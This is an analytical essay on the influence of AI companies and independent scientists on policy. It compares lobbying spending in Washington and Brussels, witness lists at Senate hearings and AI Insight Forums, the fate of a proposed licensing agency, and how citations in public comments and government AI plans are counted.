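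Researchers therefore turn to lobbying filings, which federal law has required since 1995. A company that employs lobbyists must report every quarter how much it spent on federal lobbying, to the nearest $10,000. It must also name its lobbyists, the bills and subjects they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted.

The filings do not name the officials the lobbyists met, show whether the company supported or opposed a bill, or include campaign donations. They also do not divide spending by subject, so nobody can work out how much Meta spends on lobbying about AI as opposed to child safety or antitrust. The law counts employees as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying. Few chief executives do, so Altman could have dinner with a president without having to register as a lobbyist.

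### What the companies spend in Washington

Anthropic and OpenAI have rapidly increased their lobbying spending from a low base. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report, puts Anthropic's federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as before. OpenAI's almost doubled to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, both roughly the same as in earlier years.

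The most detailed count of lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 comes from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, which Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* was the most of any large technology company.

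The $7.5 million figure is hard to reconcile with other counts. If it is 22% above the second-quarter total, the three companies spent about $6.1 million in that quarter. But Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. Nvidia would then have spent about $3 million and Anthropic even more, leaving almost nothing for OpenAI. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts the third-quarter total at nearly $6 million, which fits the lower second-quarter figures better.

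One possible cause is double counting. A company's filing includes the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees in their own filings, so adding both sets together gives too high a total. Both counts still show a record quarter, but a comparison between companies is reliable only if the same person counted their spending in the same way.

Companies with opposing aims can both add to the lobbying total, so it shouldn't all be treated as pressure against regulation. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic's spending grew fastest in the first half of the year, shortly before Amodei publicly called for AI development to slow down. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

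### Spending in Brussels, and the missing side of the ledger

The European figures come from the EU's transparency register, where organisations also declare their yearly lobbying costs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, added up the digital industry's declarations. Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, reports their totals as €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, a rise of 33.6% from 2023 to 2025. Meta declared €10 million a year, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each.

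These are probably underestimates because, as *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* explains, organisations declare their costs in bands and the two groups used the bottom of each band. The register also depends heavily on honest reporting. Daniel Freund, a member of the European Parliament, complains in *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026) that the register is not legally mandatory and has no effective sanctions.

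The AI Act alone does not explain the rise. Most of the increase came after negotiators agreed the Act's main terms in December 2023. By 2025 the industry was campaigning to pause the Act's application, but it was also opposing the EU's rules on online content and on competition in digital markets. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral had only recently set up in Brussels, and most of the money came from other companies.

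LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026) puts the technology sector's spending at €73 million, less than half the 2025 total of €151 million. This doesn't show a collapse in spending, because the newer figure counts only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million, whereas the older one covers the whole digital industry. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) reports that, on the narrower measure, spending by large technology companies has risen by nearly 60% since 2020.

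These totals cover only businesses and their associations, not the groups that promote scientists' concerns, so they cannot show by how much the companies outspend the other side. A researcher could fill part of the gap in Washington, where the Future of Life Institute and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety file under the same law as OpenAI, but those filings would mostly cover campaigners. Lobbying money measures the companies' effort fairly well but the scientists' hardly at all, because a professor who briefs a senator without being paid to lobby files nothing.

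### When access fails or backfires

Altman's European tour was an early case where access did not help. In May 2023, between meetings with heads of government, he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Dragoş Tudorache, who was leading the Parliament's work on the law, said he did not expect it to be diluted soon, ThePrint reported. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused Altman of attempted blackmail. By 26 May Altman said the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The public threat made it harder for lawmakers to give way, at least openly. This episode does not show what OpenAI's staff were achieving in private.

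Three years later, the G7 lunch gave the same companies extensive access to heads of government. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports, partly from anonymous sources, that Amodei and Hassabis asked for a coalition to shape international rules and that Altman wanted a forum for testing models. Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

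The White House lunch of 29 September 2026 is more revealing because the executives there disagreed. Amodei had called for leading companies to slow down, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had played down the danger and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. Trump had promised that day never to "stifle" the technology.

The meeting ended with a voluntary accord under which companies would adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text left open the possibility that laws might follow "over time". Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

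Zuckerberg and Amodei both attended the lunch, and the accord was much closer to Zuckerberg's position. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who traced the idea to Zuckerberg's thinking at a state dinner the week before. That could be real influence, but the claim rests on one person, and Trump already had reasons to want a light agreement. *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* (Gold, 2026), published the day before the lunch, noted that his administration had been rejecting sweeping AI rules for some time. Zuckerberg may have supplied the form of a policy that Trump would have chosen anyway. The evidence on Amodei is clearer, because he had access and publicly asked for a slowdown but did not get one.

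Within a month, the executives' prominence had become a problem for them. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up*, reported for Axios that lawmakers and White House advisers saw AI leaders as a political liability. Republican Senator John Curtis called the industry out of touch with ordinary Americans, and Democratic Representative Ro Khanna said the public could not trust billionaires with its safety. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno had written to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary".

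Anthropic's trouble came partly from the September lunch, which Amodei attended without disclosing safety incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published an account the next evening. One official accused it of "hiding the ball", and the company replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. The delay might have looked like ordinary caution without the lunch, but officials could treat Amodei's silence as deception because he had met the president while the reviews were under way.

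Anthropic then proposed a federal AI safety bill that would have overridden state laws, although the company had broadly opposed overriding them. One of its senior policy staff later walked back parts of the proposal. Curi writes that distrust in Washington is growing as a result.

Some of this hostility was probably for show. The critics spoke less than two weeks before the midterm elections, when polls showed that most Americans thought AI was bad for society, so politicians of both parties had good reason to distance themselves from its best-known promoters. Several of the harshest remarks came from unnamed sources. A senator who insults an executive in October may still vote as the company hopes in December, and officials who distrust a company may keep dealing with it. Anthropic says it is working with the administration's AI task force, which is writing the rules for reporting incidents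 like Anthropic's.

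## Appearances before legislative committees

Testifying to a legislature offers more opportunity for influence than most meetings, because the witness can argue a case to the people who write the law, usually in public. Legislatures also publish their witnesses' names, so hearings are easier to count than private White House meetings. But witnesses need an invitation, and the politicians who invite them have their own aims.

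### Who chooses the witnesses

In the US Congress, the committee's chair has the final say on who testifies. *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that committees generally look for a range of views but may decide to hear only one side. In both chambers, the minority party can demand at least one day for its own witnesses. It rarely has to make this demand, according to the service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), because the majority normally invites some of the minority's witnesses after negotiation.

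Committees also consider publicity. According to the Senate guide, they may place celebrity witnesses where they will draw media coverage. Sam Altman's invitation to testify in May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, is therefore weak evidence that senators valued his advice.

The chair's purpose also affects which kinds of witnesses appear. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You classified the affiliations of witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. Federal officials made up 25% of the witnesses, corporations 8.85%, and universities and think tanks together 8.45%. Committees invited more researchers and officials when they were exploring a subject before there was a bill, and more trade associations, unions and membership groups once they had a bill to promote.

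When the president's party did not control Congress, committees heard from fewer officials and from more people at universities and think tanks. A committee chair may therefore invite a professor to testify partly out of distrust of the president's officials.

UK Parliament's *Witnesses and oral evidence* tells MPs that select committees, which examine the work of government departments, choose their witnesses collectively. In *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, Geddes (2018) drew on 14 weeks inside the House of Commons committee office and 43 interviews, and found that political balance was the main concern in choosing witnesses. Committees also wanted confident speakers who could come at short notice, which favoured people based near London. One member of staff told Geddes that MPs absorb evidence better from a witness who is "glib, persuasive, authoritative". This gives a chief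 executive with media training an advantage over most academics.

Universities supplied 8.1% of the 3,225 witnesses in the 2013–14 session, close to the American figure, and the civil service and public sector supplied 36.8%. Anyone can send a committee written evidence, but Geddes (2023) finds that committees usually prefer to base their reports on what they hear in person. Geddes cites research on seven committees which found that governments accepted 40% of their recommendations between 1997 and 2010, but only 14% of those that called for a large change.

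In the European Parliament, each political group has a coordinator on each committee. The coordinators usually agree on the list of speakers, so the list reflects a bargain among the groups more than the chair's plan.

### Recounting the Senate's AI witnesses

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the six Senate hearings that Leach studied, which ran from May 2023 to September 2024. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and that ten of the sixteen were industry representatives. But the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, and the industry's share of them depends on how a coder classifies those with more than one affiliation.

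Leach labels eight of the 21 people as technology industry only. Including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academia and industry, brings the total to ten. Adding Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and William Saunders, who had past or partial company ties, brings it to 13. David Evan Harris is arguably the 14th, because he had worked on responsible AI at Meta, which Leach's label for him omits. The industry's share therefore ranges from 38% to 67%, depending on who is counted.

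Leach does not explain the figure of ten of sixteen. It may come from counting Marcus and Bengio as industry and leaving out the four witnesses at the hearing on journalism and a state official who spoke about election deepfakes. Other selections give the same result, so this is only a guess.

The next table sorts all 21 by the rule this comparison uses for builders and outsiders, with the media industry as a separate group.

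| Group | Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI company executives | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | 3 |
| Other technology industry | Christina Montgomery (IBM), William Dally (NVIDIA), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (DeepMedia) | 5 |
| Independent scientists and scholars | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis | 3 |
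| Mixed group | Bengio, Marcus, Toner, Mitchell, Saunders, Harris | 6 |
| Media companies and associations | Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch | 3 |
| Government | David Scanlan | 1 |

These hearings do not support a ranking of the two groups, because the totals depend on who is counted. Only Altman and Amodei led specialist AI laboratories. Including Microsoft's Smith brings the number of AI builders to three, and including IBM's witness would bring it to four, since IBM also develops language models. Russell is the only independent witness who does technical research on AI; Hartzog is a law professor and Jarvis teaches journalism. If builders are counted as three, they outnumber independent AI scientists three to one, equal independent academics of all kinds, and are outnumbered seven to three when the academics in the mixed group (Bengio, Marcus, Toner and Harris) are included.

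The broadest industry total is the most misleading because it counts Toner, Mitchell, Saunders and Harris as industry voices, although the subcommittee invited them to its last hearing as insiders who could criticise the companies. Toner had sat on the OpenAI board that tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Saunders had resigned from OpenAI.

Businesses and academics were both better represented than in the long-run figures from Ban and colleagues. Businesses and their associations, including the media ones, supplied 11 of the 21 witnesses, or 52%, against about 17% of all witnesses since 1960. Academics supplied a third, against 8.45% for universities and think tanks. Government nearly disappeared, with one state official and nobody from a federal agency. That is roughly what one would expect of a committee exploring a new subject when few agencies had expertise in it, although 21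 people are too few to test the explanation.

### Whether senators adopted the companies' ideas

A head count cannot show whose arguments the senators believed, so Leach grouped passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes and wrote memos on the understandings of AI that participants shared. Leach drew the three shared ideas of great benefits, inevitability and national rivalry from these themes and memos.

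The coding began from Lukes's idea that power can shape what people want, and Leach looked in particular for framings that the industry dominated, which made finding some likely. Leach also illustrates each theme with quotations but doesn't count how often each group of witnesses voiced it, so we can't tell from the study whether executives pressed these ideas harder than scientists did.

Leach's best evidence of influence is that Blumenthal gave the same examples of AI's benefits as Altman but left out his caveat. In May 2023, Altman said that AI might one day help to address climate change and cure cancer, but that OpenAI's current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses." The timing and the matching examples are consistent with influence, but almost anyone praising AI would choose these examples.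 Senator Dick Durbin said at the first hearing that he had already heard about AI's enormous potential, and outsiders made the same case, as Russell's estimate of AI's cash value shows.

The sequence fits national rivalry less well. Leach says that senators took up this theme after industry representatives had laid it out, but Senator Chris Coons worried at the first hearing about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party. The NVIDIA and DeepMedia executives whom Leach quotes on the subject testified months later. Gupta, the DeepMedia executive, warned against China's state-driven model of regulation and attributed the comparison to a book by a Columbia law professor, so at least part of this supposedly corporate idea came from a university.

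### The closed AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were inadequate for AI. He and three other senators held nine private AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. According to Fortune (2023), 165 guests attended. Miller (2023) collected the guest lists in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* for Tech Policy Press. At the first six forums, 44 of the 108 guests came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and trade unions) and 14 from academia.

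Most of the industry guests did not work for AI developers. Miller names all 143 guests at the last eight forums, and ten of them represented companies that build general AI models: three from Microsoft, two from Google, and one each from Meta, Cohere, Stability AI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Another 19 are listed under a university or an academic research institute, not counting university think tanks and people listed first under a company. By this count, academics had almost twice as many seats as the companies building general AI models. However, several of the 19 were economists or lawyers, and one was Bengio, who belongs in the mixed group.

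Including the missing first forum changes the comparison, because about 60% of its 22 guests were well-known figures from technology companies, among them Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. More than 65 senators attended, but the rules barred them from asking questions. Russell and Bengio spoke at the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, alongside Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts who attended any of that forum, though many congressional staff were there. Counting guests does not capture this difference in audience.

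Some guests would be hard to classify even with a complete list. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms and attended the first forum, could be counted under either academia or technology organisations. Miller places her at UC Berkeley, while the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* calls her "Mozilla's Deb Raji".

The hosts also steered what their guests talked about. At the ninth forum, on national security, Schumer raised the theme of national rivalry before any executive spoke. His opening remarks, of about 450 words, mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times, and he then put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

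At the eighth forum, Senator Chuck Schumer asked all 17 guests to estimate the probability that AI would end in disaster. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI, and said he was a little surprised that senators had invited them. No public transcript can confirm this. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, does not record who gave which answer in the room.

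The hosts published their conclusions in May 2024. They urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, and left most questions of regulation to the committees. Industry guests at the second forum had pressed for research money, but academics wanted it too. The $32 billion figure came from the 2021 report of a national commission on AI that Schmidt had chaired. If Schmidt influenced the total, he probably did so as chair, two years before he spoke at a forum.

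### Later hearings, and hearings in Europe

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress from January 2025, and few scientists testified at the best-known AI hearings of the following months. On 9 April the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard Schmidt, who now chaired a think tank; executives from Micron and Scale AI; and a former deputy energy secretary with a fellowship at Columbia University. On 8 May Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee heard Altman, Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave.

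On 21 May a House subcommittee heard witnesses from the US Chamber of Commerce, a venture capital firm and two policy institutes, R Street and AI Now. On 25 June the House committee on competition with China heard Jack Clark of Anthropic and two people from policy organisations. Of these 15 witnesses, three represented AI developers, five came from think tanks or similar groups, and none was a university AI researcher.

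Four prominent hearings cannot establish a shift from scientists to think tanks, although they appear to show one. They covered energy, competition and the burden of regulation, subjects on which a chair would naturally call executives and policy analysts. When Republican Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing that September on the harm chatbots can do to children, he heard from parents, a children's media charity and the American Psychological Association, but no AI executive.

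Even a real decline would not show that companies had pushed the scientists out. Ban and colleagues found that committees invite fewer researchers when one party controls both Congress and the White House, as the Republicans then did. They also grouped universities and think tanks into a single category, so their data would not show a swap between the two. A proper test would draw hearings at random from both periods and classify every witness by hand.

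Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), who compiled the *C-QUERI* dataset of questions and answers from 16,130 hearings, report that official transcripts appear between two months and two years after a hearing. For the most recent hearings, the coder would therefore have to work from the committees' own web pages. The data accompanying the transcripts sometimes omit witnesses.

In Britain, the Commons science committee began taking oral evidence on the governance of AI in January 2023. Its first session had four witnesses: Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen of Oxford University, a representative of the trade association techUK, and the head of a health AI company. Academics therefore outnumbered AI developers two to none, or one to none under the strict rule, which excludes Osborne because he had co-founded an AI company. The session doesn't represent the whole inquiry, which later heard from Google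 and Microsoft, but it shows that a committee could think of AI as a subject for university researchers before executives such as Altman had become familiar to politicians.

The European Parliament's most obvious series of AI hearings was held by its special committee on AI, which worked from 2020 to 2022. It finished before ChatGPT was released, so its guest lists would be of little help in identifying who shaped the rules for general-purpose models. By 2023 the members leading work on the AI Act were negotiating its text, and a company or scientist with a view on a clause had more to gain from reaching them than from speaking at a public hearing.

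### What became of the licensing agency

The proposal for a federal AI agency, which made the first Senate hearing famous, is the clearest test of whether testimony changed anything in Washington. At that hearing, on 16 May 2023, Altman urged Congress to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards. Marcus also wanted an agency, and a safety review before companies released a model widely. Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and argued for "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. In July Russell told the same subcommittee that the country was bound to need a regulator.

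On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for an AI law that included the idea. Its first point was a licensing regime run by an independent body, and developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would have to register with that body. Four days later Smith of Microsoft supported the plan at the subcommittee's third hearing.

This is uptake, and the outline came after the testimony, which is consistent with influence. The dates don't show whose testimony mattered, since Altman, Marcus and Russell had all asked for an agency. Some senators also had the idea already. Michael Bennet had introduced a bill for a federal commission on digital platforms in 2022, and Lindsey Graham pressed the witnesses at the May hearing to agree that an agency should license AI. The witnesses may mainly have given senators confidence that both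 the industry and its critics would support a licensing plan.

The outline also complicates Leach's argument about inevitability. Leach uses Blumenthal's remark that a pause would not happen to show how that belief narrowed what senators would consider. But about six weeks after the remark, Blumenthal proposed requiring the most advanced developers to get permission from a regulator. He evidently thought the government could control AI companies even if it could not stop them.

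Congress never turned the outline into law, and Altman, its most famous supporter, moved away from the idea. At Cruz's hearing in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, but Congress has not passed that either.

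## Written comments and citations in official documents

Anyone can send written evidence to a government. US agencies generally have to ask for public comments on the rules they propose, and an unknown professor can reply just as Sam Altman can. When governments later publish plans and laws, the footnotes are a second written record of which work officials chose to cite.

Written comments submitted to a government are easy to confuse with citations in its official documents. A university can fill its submission with research papers that no official reads, and a government can cite a scientist who never contacted it. Researchers also know far more about the comments than about the citations.

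### What groups send to US agencies

Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington conducted the most detailed study of submissions on AI. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and selected 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file for one proposed rule or request for information. They kept only dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

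The dockets received 13,698 comments. The team dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, and removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 substantive comments. Businesses sent 709 of these, more than any other group.

The team used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the evidence in so many documents, with separate instructions for comments that cite sources through hyperlinks, footnotes or reference lists. They tested it on comments they had marked up by hand. About 82% of the citing sentences it picked out were correct, and it found about 90% of the citing sentences the team had marked. The final set has 26,540 citations. Slightly more than half are to websites, a fifth are to research articles, and the rest are to government publications and legal sources.

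Longer comments contain more citations, so a simple average would favour whichever group writes the longest comments. The team therefore used a regression that adjusts for comment length, repeated comments from the same organisation, and differences between dockets.

The results are rate ratios, which divide the number of citations expected in a group's comment by the number expected in a business comment of the same length. A ratio of 2 means twice as many citations as in the business comment. The last column below shows each ratio multiplied by 4.0, the number of citations the model predicts for a business comment of typical length.

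| Group | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | baseline | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

In the table, universities and campaigners both cite clearly more than businesses. The top four groups don't differ significantly from one another, so the table doesn't show that universities cite more than campaigners. In the same model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a university cites roughly as much as a business that writes twice as many words.

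The gap is much wider for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the business rate (95% interval 4.6 to 14.6). Civil society groups cited research at 3.4 times the business rate. Trade associations cited it about as often as businesses did but used far more legal and government sources. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies describe their own experience and their associations make the legal case.

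Of 779 commenting organisations, 55.8% cited their own work, but 38 organisations made 54.8% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so heavy self-citation seems to be a habit of particular organisations more than of industry. The team had expected businesses to dominate because a 2021 study of food-industry submissions on public health had found that pattern.

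Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of businesses using public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. That is a fair reading of the citations, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A company that describes its own safety tests without citing any papers gives officials evidence they can get nowhere else, yet that passage adds nothing to the citation count. Tran and colleagues also call civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker. Their data does not establish this, because they did not record what each comment asked for, and a campaigner can cite fifty papers that all support one demand.

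The eightfold difference also does not compare AI developers such as OpenAI with independent scientists such as Stuart Russell, because the team sorted organisations by industry code. "Business" covers any kind of company that commented on AI, and "university" covers medical and law schools as well as computer scientists. The team did the sorting with an AI tool that was right 84% of the time in a test on 100 organisations.

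The study's most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they cannot observe how the citations affected regulators, partly because many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule. The study measures voice rather than whether comments change final rules.

### How policy-citation databases work

Scholars increasingly turn to Overton, a commercial index of policy documents that started in 2019, to see whose research governments use. Its software collects documents, looks for passages that resemble references and extracts details such as the title and year. It then searches for a match in Crossref, a registry that gives scholarly works permanent identifiers. When it finds one, researchers can use the identifier to look up the authors and where they worked.

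In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 17.5 million documents in the index and found that only 7.7% cited scholarly work. The references were spread very unevenly, with none in the typical document and more than 14,000 in one. This makes the plain average of 1.36 references per document misleading, so the team preferred a logarithm-based average of 0.17, which gives less weight to documents with very many references. A difference between two governments' average citation counts may therefore come from a few very long reports.

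Overton also defines a policy document broadly. Governments supply 85.7% of the index, but it includes documents from think tanks, international organisations and some advocacy groups. If a think tank cites a professor's paper, the professor gains a "policy citation" even if no official has seen either document. A study of influence on governments should therefore exclude think tank documents first.

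The method works better in some fields than in others. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) gives health, economics, social care and the environment as examples of topics with enough links to research for useful analysis. It also reports that citation counts agreed with peer reviewers' judgements of research impact in some disciplines. Adie works for Overton, so he has an interest in the result, but the comparison with reviewers is a reasonable check. AI is not among the examples and is likely to be harder to analyse. Much AI research first appears as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Most preprints have identifiers from a registry other than Crossref, so a search of Crossref alone could miss them. It could also miss the safety frameworks and model reports that AI companies publish on their own websites. A low count for company research might therefore only reflect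 the format in which companies publish.

Even a perfect index would miss ideas that officials use without naming a source. It would also count citations that made no difference, such as when an official adds a respectable paper to support a decision already made, or when an American agency cites a comment it goes on to reject.

### Preprints and party politics

Preprints matter to this comparison because companies and universities can give them to officials within days, without waiting for peer review. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, preprints made up 41.9% of citations to research articles, with no significant difference between groups. About 44% of the preprints later passed peer review, though many of the rest were recent and may still pass. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% when universities cited theirs.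 Only 117 business citations were of this kind, and Tran and colleagues treat the difference as a lead for further work.

Much less is known about preprints in governments' own documents. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne as showing that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024, but the figure may not describe official documents. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, a closely related study by Suh, Bang and Han (2025), reports very similar numbers for academic articles that mention AI and policy. In Europe, for example, the share of such articles citing at least one arXiv preprint rose from 4.8% to 38.4%. They state that they did not examine government publications. Some figures in their text also disagree with their tables, including the European rate for 2024, which appears as both 48.1% and 38.4%. The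 safest conclusion is that scholars who write about AI policy now cite preprints more often, but it is unclear whether officials do too.

There is better evidence that politics affects which research policymakers cite. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, a 2025 study in *Science* by Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, examined congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main American parties. According to Tran and colleagues, it found that the two sides cite largely different research, and that only 5% of cited papers were cited by both.

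If AI policy follows this pattern, a scientist's citation count could fall after an election even if the work and the scientist's efforts to promote it stayed the same. The count could also rise because a new majority wanted research that supports its plans. The finding covers policy in general, so it doesn't establish how far citations of AI research divide by party. Even so, a comparison of company executives and independent scientists should cover documents from both parties.

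### A rule for classifying references

Before counting references by affiliation, a coder needs a rule for papers with several authors. The rule used here has four parts:

- A work counts as independent if none of its authors had a company post when it came out, and as company work if all of them did.
- A work with both kinds of author goes in a mixed group.
- A work without named authors takes the category of its publisher.
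- A government publication counts as a government source, whoever wrote it.

The alternative is to divide the credit equally among the authors, so that a paper by nine professors and one Google engineer counts as 90% independent. That gives a precise-looking number but assumes that every author contributed equally, when the engineer may have supplied all the data.

A mixed group is useful only if authors disclose their ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined the affiliations of 17 people who wrote a 2024 article calling for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence. Five had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded firms such as World Labs and Databricks. The article's website later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations,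 without identifying them. A database that relied on the printed affiliations would have counted the article as independent, but the rule above puts it in the mixed group.

Casper and colleagues have a stake in the dispute, since they argue that demands for more evidence can delay regulation, but readers can check the affiliations. They also cite a 2020 study in which Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had worked for a big technology company or received money from one. If past funding counted as a company tie, almost no one would be classed as independent. The rule therefore covers only posts held at the time of publication, which makes it workable but lenient.

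### References in American, British and European documents

The US count covers all 30 footnotes in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which set out the Trump administration's AI policy. The British count covers the first 20 footnotes in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Two of those 20 contain only calculations and one names two sources, which leaves 19 references.

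| Source of the reference | US plan | UK plan, first 20 footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public bodies | 30 | 11 |
| Independent academics and research institutes | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed group | 0 | 1 |
| Think tanks | 0 | 2 |
| AI companies | 0 | 0 |
| Other industry | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 19 |

The American plan cites neither builders nor outsiders. Its footnotes cite 14 laws, ten presidential documents, five publications from federal offices and a speech by Vice President JD Vance. The closest thing to a research paper is a study of deepfake detection from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. No footnote cites the public comments the White House collected for the plan.

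Some of the plan's citations express disapproval. The White House cites President Biden's Executive Order 14110 to celebrate its repeal, and it cites NIST's guide to managing AI risks to order the removal of the guide's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A database that treats every citation as a sign of influence would credit both documents.

The American plan also shows the limits of counting citations. One section calls for research into interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), control and robustness, but has no footnotes. University scientists and company laboratories both work on these problems, and officials could have heard about them from either. Both groups therefore have zero citations in this section, but that is not evidence that either lacked influence.

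The British plan draws on a wider range of sources, partly because it resembles a consultant's report more than a statement by ministers. The UK government describes it as 50 recommendations prepared under Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chairs a public research agency. Its two independent academic sources are a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and a study of women in AI from the Alan Turing Institute.

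The mixed source is Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report. Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google were among the 2024 edition's authors. A coder who looked only at the publisher would have raised the academic total from two to three and missed the contribution of AI company staff.

The academic citations all appear in the plan's discussion of skills and talent, where they support points such as the number of AI graduates. The footnotes on regulation and safety cite only public bodies: the health service, the science department and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Nothing in the footnotes suggests that Clifford used academic work to decide how the government should treat powerful models.

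The three industry references are a manifesto from a start-up lobby group and two footnotes that read "Business leader interviews, August 2024". The interviews are the only support given for the claims that AI assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time and that AI can cut the time needed to produce some professional documents by 20–80%. The UK government does not identify the interviewees, so readers can't check what they said or tell whether they included AI developers.

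The government total also includes work with company involvement, in this case a French government report on AI by a commission whose members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral. The report counts as neither company work nor mixed under the rule for government publications. Reclassifying it would change one number in a small table, but the same problem could affect much larger counts, because governments often ask committees of outsiders to write their reports.

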